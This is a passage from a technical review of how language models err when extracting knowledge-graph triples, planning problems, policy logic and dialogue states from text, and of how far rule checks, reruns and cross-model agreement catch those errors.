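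Each graph's score was the cost of the edits needed to turn it into the reference graph, divided by the cost of deleting the model's graph and building the reference from nothing. A passage passed if its score was under 10%. For two graphs of equal size, this allows edits worth nearly a fifth of one graph, so the test is more lenient than the 10% threshold suggests.

| Best result among the combinations | Passages within 10% | Passages within 20% |
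|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 15.3% | 36.0% |
| Fifteen worked examples in the prompt | 45.9% | 67.6% |

Even these scores may overstate how well the models extract facts. Fourteen of the 111 passages contained nothing relevant, so the right answer was an empty graph. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 12.6%, or 14 of 111, in all eight of its runs that had no examples and used Turtle, a standard ontology format. It probably got only the empty passages right. If the best run with examples also got all 14 right, it passed only 37 of the 97 passages that had something to extract, or 38%. A model had also drafted the reference graphs, using a prompt with the same fifteen examples, so the examples may have helped the test models match the conventions of those graphs.

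A newer model also had trouble with news and encyclopedia articles. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, Sun (2026) gave GPT-5.2 each article with a list of its entities and a list of permitted relations, which removes most of the work in the first three steps. The model's F1 was 67% on 200 articles from the DWIE dataset and 30% on 998 articles from DocRED.

Text made almost entirely of conditions may be harder still. *Guideline2Graph* (2026) tested ways to turn clinical guidelines into decision graphs, in which an edge leads from one decision to the next. On one small part of the graph, an existing method called Doc2KG returned 29 triples and found three of the four in the reference. On the complete graph, it returned 88 triples, and only one matched any of the 56 in the reference. The paper presents a rival method, so its team had a reason to show Doc2KG at its weakest.

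### Open extraction

Open extraction lets the model choose its own relations, and sometimes its own entity types. In *LKD-KGC* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a model found 66 entity types in 62 articles of software documentation. The team didn't define relations, because the number of possible ones grows too quickly. Open extraction suits a company whose documents nobody has catalogued, but it leaves no list of right answers to score against.

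Chen and colleagues had seven models extract triples from 17 papers on children's mental wellbeing, about 3,200 sentences in total, with no ontology and no examples. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the seven, scored the triples from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness. These are five of the seven models, with the size of the graph each built from a subset of the papers.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Triples | Nodes in the largest connected piece |
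|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 4.95 | 6,601 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.64 | 4.88 | 6,346 | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.59 | 4.83 | 5,954 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 4.62 | 3,994 | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.98 | 4.28 | 5,138 | 13.7% |

GPT-4o extracted 40% fewer triples than GPT-5.4 but scored only a third of a point lower on comprehensiveness. Without reference triples, there is no way to tell whether GPT-5.4 split the same content into smaller pieces or GPT-4o missed a lot and the judge's score barely reflected it.

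GPT-5.4's graph scored highest but was also the most fragmented. It had 10,307 nodes and 6,601 triples, so it must have had at least 3,700 separate pieces. A program cannot follow a path from one piece to another, even if every triple is correct. Splitting long phrases and adding broader concepts joined some of the pieces, but GPT-5.4's largest piece still held only 2% of its nodes.

Accuracy is often high when people check triples only against the text. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports flaws in 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a research agent extracted, and 0.65% had no basis in the evidence. Precision was therefore nearly 98%, but the paper does not count the facts that the agent missed.

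### True triples that count as errors

Like the human-made keys for trial reports, reference triples can be incomplete, so an extractor loses points for finding facts that the annotators missed. When another team revised the answer key for the articles in DocRED, the number of reference triples rose from 12,275 to 34,631.

An extractor that returned exactly the revised answer key would have had a precision of about 34% and an F1 of 51% under the old key. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 29.8% under the old key to 28.6% under the revised one, because more of its triples counted as right but many more facts counted as missed.

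The revision changed which method looked best. Sun scored eight ways of using GPT-5.2 under both keys, without rerunning any of them, and the methods ranked first and fifth under the old key swapped places under the new one.

Evaluations of entity linking can also count correct answers as errors. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) examined 100 apparent errors that models made when linking names in historical documents. In 41 of them, the model's answer was correct or closely related to the right one. Many of these arose because annotators had wrongly marked a name as having no entry in the knowledge base.

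### Models as judges

Many teams avoid writing an answer key by having a second model judge each extracted triple. This gives a precision figure, but a judge that is given only the extracted triples cannot count the ones the extractor missed.

The judges are also imperfect. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with five human experts on 249 triples and chose GPT-4.1 because it agreed with the experts most often, on 81%. In *GRID* (2026), which extracts graphs from security reports, people were shown the judge's labels and agreed with 80.6% of those used for precision and 91.4% of those used for recall. Seeing the labels first probably raised both figures.

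*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports much better agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of three annotators on 97.7% of 1,000 triples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.798. These figures imply that about 94% of the triples were supported by their evidence, so a judge that approved every triple would have agreed with the majority about 94% of the time. Gemini's kappa with each annotator was about the same as the annotators' kappa with one another, which is better evidence that it can stand in for a person on this task.

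*KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) scores extracted triples without an answer key or a judge. Its program parses each sentence, builds an ideal graph from the noun phrases and verbs, and measures how far the extracted triples are from that graph, where zero is a perfect score.

| Source of the triples | WebNLG | TinyButMighty | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
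| ClausIE, a rule-based program | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Small GPT-4-era model | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The measure gives lower scores for missing content and lost negation. But it rewards triples that follow the sentence's grammar closely, which favours a program like ClausIE, and on one dataset the GPT model's triples even scored higher than the human-written ones. It would also give a good score to the pair (Harrow & Lint, supplies, Northgate School) and (council, approves, bid), because they keep most of the nouns and both verbs, even though they turn a condition into two facts.

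### What a wrong merge does

Building a knowledge graph from many documents requires deciding when two names refer to the same thing. If one thing is split across several nodes, searches miss facts. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer with four separate nodes, where a search starting from one misses the drugs linked to the others. Wrongly merging two different things adds false facts to the graph.

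Suppose the Northgate School in Leeds belongs to the Aire Trust and the one in York belongs to the Minster Trust. If a system merges them, the graph will show each school belonging to both trusts. It will also assign every other fact about one school, such as its pupil numbers, head teacher and suppliers, to the other. These false statements come from the merge, so checking each extracted triple against its source would not reveal them.

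Wrongly merging two entities does more damage when each has more facts. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a graph with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, or about 24 per entity. Wrongly merging two average entities would therefore attach about 24 false facts to each. The facts came from a model's memory rather than from documents, but the merging problem is the same. Their pipeline gives each entity a short description so that a model can tell Munich the city from *Munich* the film.

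Hu and colleagues checked samples of the merges by hand and found that 98 of 100 were right when the names were identical and 91 of 100 when they differed. Because the samples were small, the true error rate for merges with different names could be from about 5% to 16%.

One wrong match can also join whole groups, because a system that decides A is B and B is C has to treat A and C as the same too. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a system that reconsiders each match in light of neighbouring ones. On a dataset of films, this undid about 12% of the model's early false matches. A system that merges more cautiously makes fewer such errors but leaves more things split across several nodes.

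### How a false triple spreads

Many graphs come with rules that derive new triples from old ones. Suppose the council rejects Harrow & Lint's bid, but the graph already has the false triple (Harrow & Lint, supplies, Northgate School). It also has two true triples: the school is part of the Aire Trust, and the Aire Trust is part of the Yorkshire Buying Group. The ontology has two ordinary rules:

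- If X supplies Y, and Y is part of Z, then X supplies Z.
- If X supplies Y, then Y is a customer of X.

Under the first rule, Harrow & Lint becomes a supplier of the trust and of the buying group. Under the second, the school, the trust and the group become its customers. The graph now contains six false triples instead of one, assuming that the company supplies no other member of the group.

If the system has also merged the two schools, the graph lists Harrow & Lint as a supplier of the Minster Trust in York and the trust as its customer. Both triples would be false even if the council had approved the bid.

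The rules can derive true facts as well as false ones, so their value depends on the accuracy of the triples they start from. Sun applied 25 published rules to GPT-5.2's output on DWIE, and F1 rose from 67.1% to 71.1%. The derived triples were about as accurate as the extracted ones. When Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, extracted triples from DocRED without examples, only 10.5% of the triples derived from its output matched the original answer key. That key is incomplete, so the true figure is probably higher, but most of the derived triples were still likely to be wrong.

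### What ontology constraints catch

An ontology can also rule triples out. If only companies can supply things, a program will reject (May 2026, supplies, Northgate School). If a person can have only one date of birth, the program will flag two dates, though it can't tell which is wrong. The same kind of constraint might expose the merged schools, since a school has one postcode, but it won't if the York entry has no postcode.

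In Sun's tests, constraints allowing only one value removed very little, deleting a total of two of GPT-5.2's triples across eight runs on DWIE. In DocRED, whenever something had two values for the same kind of date, both were the same date at different levels of detail, such as "1953" and "March 1953", so deleting one of each pair would have corrected nothing.

Constraints of this kind don't catch plausible false triples. All six false triples about Harrow & Lint have a subject and object of the right type, and none contradicts anything else in the graph. To detect them, the program would need the information that the council rejected the bid.

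Some tests of conformance are weaker still. *AutoOntic* (2026) points out that the conformance score in Text2KGBench, a common benchmark, checks only whether the relation's name is in the ontology, so (Leeds, supplies, 2026) would pass. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) makes the opposite error by counting any relation outside the ontology as a hallucination, even when the report contains the words for it, such as "driven by".

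*TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) separately checks whether the source supports a triple, whether the triple obeys the schema, and whether it contradicts other triples. It defines measures for each check but presents only a proof of concept, without an error rate.

### What cleaning removes

A system can also clean the graph after building it. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) merged similar entities, reducing their number by 40%, then deleted triples that a model rated as unreliable. On four datasets, a model compared the answers that four graph-based question-answering systems gave before and after cleaning.

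Overall, the cleaned graph won between 50.0% and 58.4% of the time in the 16 comparisons. The percentages are consistent with about 250 questions per dataset, which would give a standard error of about three points, so many of these wins are close to ties. Still, the cleaned graph never lost overall, and it was much smaller.

Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining triples were correct. On two datasets, they could remove 70% of the entities by merging before the answers became worse than those from the original graph, although at that level the system was merging entities that only slightly resembled each other. Such merging may not harm answers to broad questions about farming or law, but it would harm answers about which Northgate School has a contract.

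Answers are also a poor test of a graph because they may never show that facts are missing from it. In their own trial, TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues found that a capable model could answer from memory when the system had failed to retrieve the evidence.

Sun measured the harm from deleting triples in a test of Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own output. On DWIE, Self-Refine led GPT-5.2 to delete 989 triples, 48% of which were true, and F1 fell by 2.6 points. On DocRED, it raised F1 by 2.7 points under the old answer key but lowered it by 1.7 under the revised one. Part of the apparent gain came from deleting true facts that the old key lacked.

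As Zheng and colleagues define the filter, the model rates the subject, relation and object without seeing the passage they came from. It would have no reason to reject a claim that a furniture maker supplies a school, even if the passage didn't support it, and it might well delete a true but surprising fact.

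## Text translated into the state of a formal model

In a knowledge graph, true facts may contradict a false one. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, has only the extracted facts as its description of the situation. If a language model gets one of them wrong, the planner will often find a valid plan for a different situation. Recent models translate short, tidy descriptions into planning problems almost without error. The evidence is much less reassuring for problems with durations and quantities, for written rules, and for conversations in which the facts change.

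### A warehouse as a planning problem

Suppose a manager writes this:

> The warehouse has a yard, a hall and a store, with a door between each pair. The door between the hall and the store is jammed. The forklift is in the hall with nothing on its forks. Pallets 1 and 2 are in the hall and pallet 3 is in the yard. Please get all three into the store.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits them into two files. The domain file holds the rules. Here, the forklift can drive through any door that isn't jammed, lift one pallet if its forks are empty, and set a pallet down. The problem file holds the objects, initial facts and goal of one particular case, and a language model can fill it in from the text:

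```
(:objects yard hall store forklift pallet1 pallet2 pallet3)
(:init (at forklift hall) (empty forklift)
       (at pallet1 hall) (at pallet2 hall) (at pallet3 yard)
       (jammed hall store))
(:goal (and (at pallet1 store) (at pallet2 store) (at pallet3 store)))
```

A state is the set of facts that are true, so the planner treats any fact missing from the initial list as false. The initial state therefore has no null value to mark a fact as unknown. If the language model overlooks a jammed door, the planner treats the door as working.

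Each action a turns a state s into a new one, s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that the action ends and add(a) the set that it makes true. Lifting pallet 1, for example, ends the facts that it is in the hall and that the forks are empty. The shortest correct plan has 14 actions, because the forklift has to take pallets 1 and 2 round through the yard. Changing a single fact gives these results:

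| Mistake in the problem file | Shortest plan | Result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 actions | All three pallets reach the store |
| Jammed door left out | 11 actions | The forklift drives up to a door that won't open |
| Pallet 3 left out of the goal | 10 actions | Pallet 3 stays in the yard |
| Pallet 3 placed in the hall | 16 actions | The forklift goes to the hall for a pallet that isn't there |
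| Empty forks left out | No plan | Nothing moves, and the planner reports a failure |

Only the missing fact about the forks stops the planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planners reliably expose mistakes that make a problem invalid or unsolvable, as this one does. The other three mistakes leave a problem that parses and has a solution. A plan validator would approve all three plans, because it checks them against the same faulty file. Two of the plans are shorter than the correct one, so they would look like improvements.

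### Testing whether two problems are the same

Researchers used to judge a translated problem mainly by whether a planner could solve it, which would miss those three mistakes. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test that compares the model's problem with a correct one. A line-by-line comparison would be unfair, because many different files can describe the same problem. A model might name the pallets a, b and c, or add to the goal that the forks end up empty, which must be true once all three pallets are in the store.

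Zuo and colleagues count two problems with the same rules as equivalent if renaming the objects in one can give it the same initial state and goal states as the other. Their program turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and fact, and links each fact to the objects it involves. It then adds to the goal every fact that must hold in all goal states reachable from the initial state, such as which forks are empty. Finally, it joins the initial facts to the goal and looks for a one-to-one matching between the two problems' graphs that preserves every label and link.

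Joining the initial facts and the goals ensures that each goal is about the right object. "Move the pallet from the yard to the store" and "move a pallet from the hall to the store" have the same goal, one pallet in the store, and differ only in where that pallet started. If the text doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "put any two pallets in the store", the program compares the initial facts and the goals separately.

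The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problems, generated from templates. They cover three standard puzzles: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. In 2024, 96.1% of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% were therefore solvable but did not match the description.

The models often labelled objects with types, such as "block" or "room", that the supplied rules didn't use. These labels counted as errors even though they weren't misreadings, and accuracy rose sharply when the team ignored them. Even so, the best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the team had trained on the task, reached only 34.2%.

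### How far the scores have risen

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on Planetarium problems. Each model had up to three attempts per problem. After each attempt, programs checked that the file parsed, followed the rules and had a valid plan, and a language model acting as a critic compared the file with the description. If any check failed, the model received the feedback and tried again. The loop did not use the equivalence test, because in real use there is no correct file to compare with.

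| Model | Worked example in prompt | Passed all checks (%) | Equivalent to the correct problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Two years after the first results, the best models had nearly solved this benchmark, but each run had only about 60 problems, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%. The material is also easy, and a real warehouse manager would leave more unstated. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium uses fixed rules and only three puzzles, and Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their text is already close to the formal version.

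The team also tried 60 problems involving durations or numerical quantities, which suit real logistics better. Without a worked example, 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files and 93.3% of Opus 4.7's passed all the checks, but only 6.7% and 25.0% of them, respectively, matched the reference file. No equivalence test exists for these problems, so the team used a stricter comparison that allows renamed objects but otherwise requires the same facts, goal and quantity to optimise.

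Those low figures are probably due more to the comparison than to the models. On the Planetarium problems, the same comparison rejected 23.3% of the files that Opus 4.7 wrote without an example, although all of the rejected files were equivalent to the correct problem. The error rate on problems with durations and quantities is therefore unknown.

Only the critic in the loop compares the file with the text, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues read 24 outputs themselves and agreed with the critic on 13. Three of the 12 outputs it accepted misrepresented the description, and eight of the 12 it rejected were fine. Incomplete initial states were among the most common errors overall. In the ball-carrying puzzle, for instance, GPT-4.1 mini had trouble with where the balls were and which grippers were free.

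One way to avoid these errors is to get the initial state from a source other than text. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) describe a system for testing video games that reads the initial state directly from the game, so the model translates only the goal. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote 90 goals in everyday language, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 each translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

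Half of the goals were impossible to express under the rules provided, and the right answer was to say so. Of the six models' 33 errors, 18 came from writing a goal anyway, which is a form of hallucinated field. An earlier prompt that didn't explain why a goal might be inexpressible had produced many more of these errors.

### Checking answers against written rules

Theorem provers need the same kind of translation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service built on it, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service exceeds 99% soundness. An, Bayless and colleagues give a fuller evaluation in a later version of the paper. They declare no competing interests, though all but one of them work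 for AWS.

The service first uses language models to turn the policy into variables and logical rules, which an expert can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion that use the same variables. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true at once, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises.

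AWS's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, gives an example in which full-time staff with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. A full-time employee says they have worked there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible. The language model sets the variable for months of service to 18, and the solver confirms the answer. If the employee had said 18 weeks and the language model had still entered 18, the solver would have wrongly confirmed the answer, even though its logic was correct.

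To catch such errors, three models translate each exchange independently. The solver compares the meanings of the translations, so two differently worded formulas can still agree. Each translated claim gets a confidence score equal to the share of translations that imply it. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree. It can also report that the claim is valid, invalid, or either true or false depending on facts missing from the exchange.

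An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of these, 377 were correct and 186 had a flaw, such as a missing condition. The service checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. Nobody corrected the automatically generated rules.

| Set-up | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Flawed answers approved, of 558 | Soundness (%) | Approvals that were right (%) |
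|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 |

Soundness here is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so the best figure is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. Anyone relying on an approval needs to know how often approvals are right, and about one in 18 was wrong. The service also failed to approve 85% of the correct answers.

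An and colleagues defend the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a conversation will get a wrong approval. They also say that an unapproved answer can be sent back for revision or to a person. That is reasonable for a help desk but fits less well with the company's advertising. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and a June 2026 notice from AWS repeats the 99%. In the paper's test, the strictest setting classified 42.4% of answers correctly.

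Repeating the translation cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but mostly because the service approved about half as many answers. At the error rate of a single translation, that many approvals would have included about 14 wrong ones. The remaining drop from 14 to 10 could be chance, especially since the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four answers.

### When translations agree and are wrong

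All three translations use the same set of rules, so their agreement cannot reveal an error in the rules. An and colleagues found such errors in the translation of an airline's refund policy. The policy refuses refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into absolute rules that contradicted each other. Correcting the rules took people several hours. The system then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. About a third of these tests were new to the people making the corrections.

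The rules can also lack a variable for something that matters. In an example from AWS's documentation, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may approve the claim. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but someone has to read that list to catch the error.

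Sometimes a text has several reasonable translations. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, gives the example of the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One model might translate this as requiring any valid credentials, and another as requiring security certificates plus a signed token that authorises payments. If the service handles card payments under industry rules that require proof of authorisation to pay, enforcing the looser version would let forbidden requests through.

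Acar and Goldweber had experts judge 20 such cases, and choosing the formula that the most translations agreed on was unsafe in five. In their alternative, a solver ranks the candidate formulas from strict to loose. The search starts from a strict formula, and at each step a model judges whether the extra cases allowed by the next formula still satisfy the rule. The search stops at the first "no". A mistaken "no" only makes the chosen formula stricter than necessary, but a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through.

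This method was safe in all 20 cases, but not in a test of 152 further statements. Acar and Goldweber inspected only the choices that a model had flagged as suspect, and confirmed that three were unsafe. Some of the choices they didn't inspect may also be unsafe.

Another test of a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning between the original and the back-translated English than rules that passed, as measured by a separate language model. Passing is weaker evidence, because if the first translation turns 18 weeks into 18 months, the new English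 version will also have 18 months and the two logical versions will match.

### How an error lasts through a conversation

The warehouse paragraph describes a single moment, but a system in use has to keep its state up to date. Mistakes in that state persist because an action changes only the facts in del(a) and add(a) and carries all the others forward. No action in the warehouse repairs a door, so if the initial state omits the fact that the door is jammed, every later state wrongly omits it too.

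Researchers have studied this problem most closely in dialogue-state tracking, where a program records what a customer wants as the conversation goes on. The record might have variables for the town, day, time and number of people in a booking. Accuracy per variable is the share of entries across all turns that are right. Whole-state accuracy, also called joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which every variable is right.

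Suppose a customer books a delivery over five messages, and a model keeps a record of the booking with four variables. In the second message, the customer moves the delivery from Friday to Thursday, but the model leaves Friday in the record until the customer repeats the new day in the fifth message. This one mistake makes the day wrong for three turns. Accuracy per variable is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but the whole record is correct in only two of the five turns, so whole-state accuracy is 40%.

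How long errors last matters as much as how often they occur. Let e be the chance that a correct variable becomes wrong at any turn, and c the chance that a wrong one gets corrected. If e is 2% and nothing corrects mistakes, the variable has a one-in-three chance of being wrong after 20 turns (1 − 0.98²⁰). If c is 20%, the chance of being wrong levels off at e / (e + c), or about 9%. Either halving e or doubling c would reduce that to about 5%.

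Real trackers do seem to correct their errors slowly. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) examined four systems, including GPT-3.5, and found far more errors carried over from earlier turns than new ones. Missing names persisted especially long, often because a system had misinterpreted the customer's confirmation of a suggestion. In *ToolDial* (2025), a model had to track the state and choose the next action. It was right at every turn in only about 28% of 1,166 conversations, even though they averaged fewer than five customer messages. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) found that adding a second speaker makes tracking harder.

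Models from that period have since been replaced, but newer work suggests a reason for the slow corrections. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters. These models keep no separate record of the current state, so they have to work it out from the conversation each time they act. When a customer changes a value, the old one stays in the text alongside the new one.

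To measure how much each mention mattered, Dokme and Heck blocked each model's access first to the words that introduced the old value, then to those that introduced the new one, and recorded how its preference between the two values changed. Right after the value changed, the new mention had more influence in all eight models. Four turns later, the two mentions had about equal influence in four models, and the old one had more in the other four. The models may also pick up the new value from later parts of the conversation, so this doesn't mean that they usually acted on the old value.

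Many omissions didn't come from missing information either. Qwen-7B, a small model, left 687 requirements out of its database searches. In 197 of those cases, measurements of its internal activity indicated that the requirement was active, and the model favoured the correct value when asked for it directly.

Across five of the models, only 31.8% of searches matched the customer's current requirements exactly. Dokme and Heck then added a program that reads the model's internal activity, looks up missing values in the conversation and edits the search before it runs. This raised the share of exact matches to 62.1% and the task completion rate from 27.2% to 37.1%. They did not test the larger commercial models, which may keep track of changes better.

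## How far cross-checking lowers the error rate

All the kinds of extraction covered so far produce errors that look like correct entries. Finding them requires comparing the record with a set of rules, a second run of the same model, the output of a different model, or the document itself, read by a person. These checks are listed roughly from weakest and cheapest to strongest and most expensive. Comparing two models seems to remove only about half of the errors in practice, much less than it should in theory, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Nearly all of these checks miss omitted facts.

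### Rules

A program can apply some rules without a model. Suppose Harrow & Lint's customer adds the price before tax, the VAT and the delivery date to its invoice schema, and asks the extractor to quote the passage each value came from. Four simple rules then catch different errors.

| Rule | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted passage must occur in the invoice | An order number "PO-2291" | A total of 1240, quoted from the line with the price before tax |
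| Price before tax plus VAT must equal the total | A total of 1240 or 14880 | All three amounts taken from another invoice in the same file |
| Delivery can't come before issue | The two dates swapped | The delivery date entered in both fields |
| Amounts must be numbers and dates must exist | "£1,488" entered as text | Any wrong number |

Sums are the most useful of these rules because they test several values at once, but they test only whether the values are consistent with each other. If an extractor copies a whole column from a superseded table, as in the holdings report with the restatement note, the column will still add up to the old total.

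The quotation rule works only if software searches for the quoted words. A model's own claim that it found a value on a certain page is much less reliable. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a finished table and asking a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped entries between two columns and rows that had changed places. These swaps put wrong data in 40 cells, and the model cited page numbers in support of those cells. Newer models may do better, but a text search takes very little computation and doesn't report a match when the words are absent.

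Working systems usually run such rules first. *MADP* (2026), a document-processing pipeline, puts the permitted types and values in the prompt, then compares several models' answers and sends discrepancies to a person.

### Running the same model again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models extract measurements of calcium binding to a heart protein from 18 papers, five times each. Across the models, 76.4% of values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others.

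A majority vote can correct only values that differ between runs. Voting helped the least consistent models most. Single runs of Kimi K2.6 ranged from 78.4% to 95.2% correct, and its five-run majority vote scored 89.0%. GPT-5.5 never scored below 94.1% in a single run, and its majority vote scored 96.7%, the same as its best run.

Split votes also point to doubtful answers. In a second task, the models checked whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. When all five runs agreed, the answer matched the human reviewers 93.2% of the time. The match rate fell to 65.0% for four-to-one votes and 55.2% for three-to-two votes, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The framework in *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) sends answers with moderate agreement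 to a person.

Reruns can also expose hallucinated fields, since a number with no source is likely to change from run to run. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that ChatGPT-4o repeated its answers 94.1% of the time overall but only 77.2% when the source paper didn't give the value. This comparison comes from *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025), which found that 5.2% of the data ChatGPT-4o extracted were false.

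However, models repeat some fabrications very consistently. When Usman made every field compulsory, GPT-5.5 made up a public reaction forty times out of forty. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general limit: as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of items on which the model's most common answer is right, which can be low. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers to each of a set of very hard science questions. Self-agreement was high in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. No amount of rerunning would have revealed these errors, though extraction should do better because copying a number is much easier than answering such questions.

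### Comparing two models

Reviewers of medical trials often extract data in pairs and discuss their differences. Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews*, imitated this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both since replaced. The models extracted 23 items from each of 17 publications on prostate cancer. When their answers differed, the researchers gave each model the other's answer and the source, and let it revise its own.

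| Answers | Number | GPT-4-turbo accuracy | Claude 3 Opus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before comparison | 391 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Agreed at first | 342 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Disagreed at first | 49 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Agreed after critique | 25 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Still disagreed | 24 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The error rate was 6% on answers where the models agreed, compared with 10% or 11% for each model alone. Disagreement was a good warning of errors, because each model was wrong on at least half of the disputed answers.

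The mutual critique improved the models' answers less than their 0.76 accuracy on newly agreed answers suggests. It mostly separated the easier disputed answers, on which the models converged, from the harder ones, on which they didn't. Over all 49 disputed answers, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose from 0.41 to about 0.48 and Claude's from 0.50 to about 0.61. Accepting the 25 newly agreed answers would have halved the number left for a person to review, but six of them were wrong, and the error rate among accepted answers would have risen from 6% to about 7%.

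Newer models are also more accurate when they agree. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer on 910 of 1,994 items. Those answers matched the experts' wording 85.8% of the time and their meaning 95.3% of the time, while the individual models scored 80.5% to 83.4%.

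The kind of item affected accuracy more than the number of votes did. By exact match, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on simple items, 73.2% on moderately complex ones and 38.1% on items that required judging a study's methods, though only 21 items in the last group had unanimous answers. Requiring exact wording lowers all three figures, but four matching answers about a study's methods would still not be reliable enough to replace reading the paper.

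Voting across different models also works better than voting across repeated runs of one model. In a test by Romanov and colleagues on reporting criteria, voting across five runs of the same model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for voting across single runs of five different models.

### What agreement ought to achieve

People expect more from a second model because independent errors would rarely coincide. If two extractors each get 5% of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of fields and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They always agree when both are right, but may give different answers when both are wrong. The error rate among agreed answers is therefore at most 0.25 / (90.25 + 0.25), or about 0.3%.

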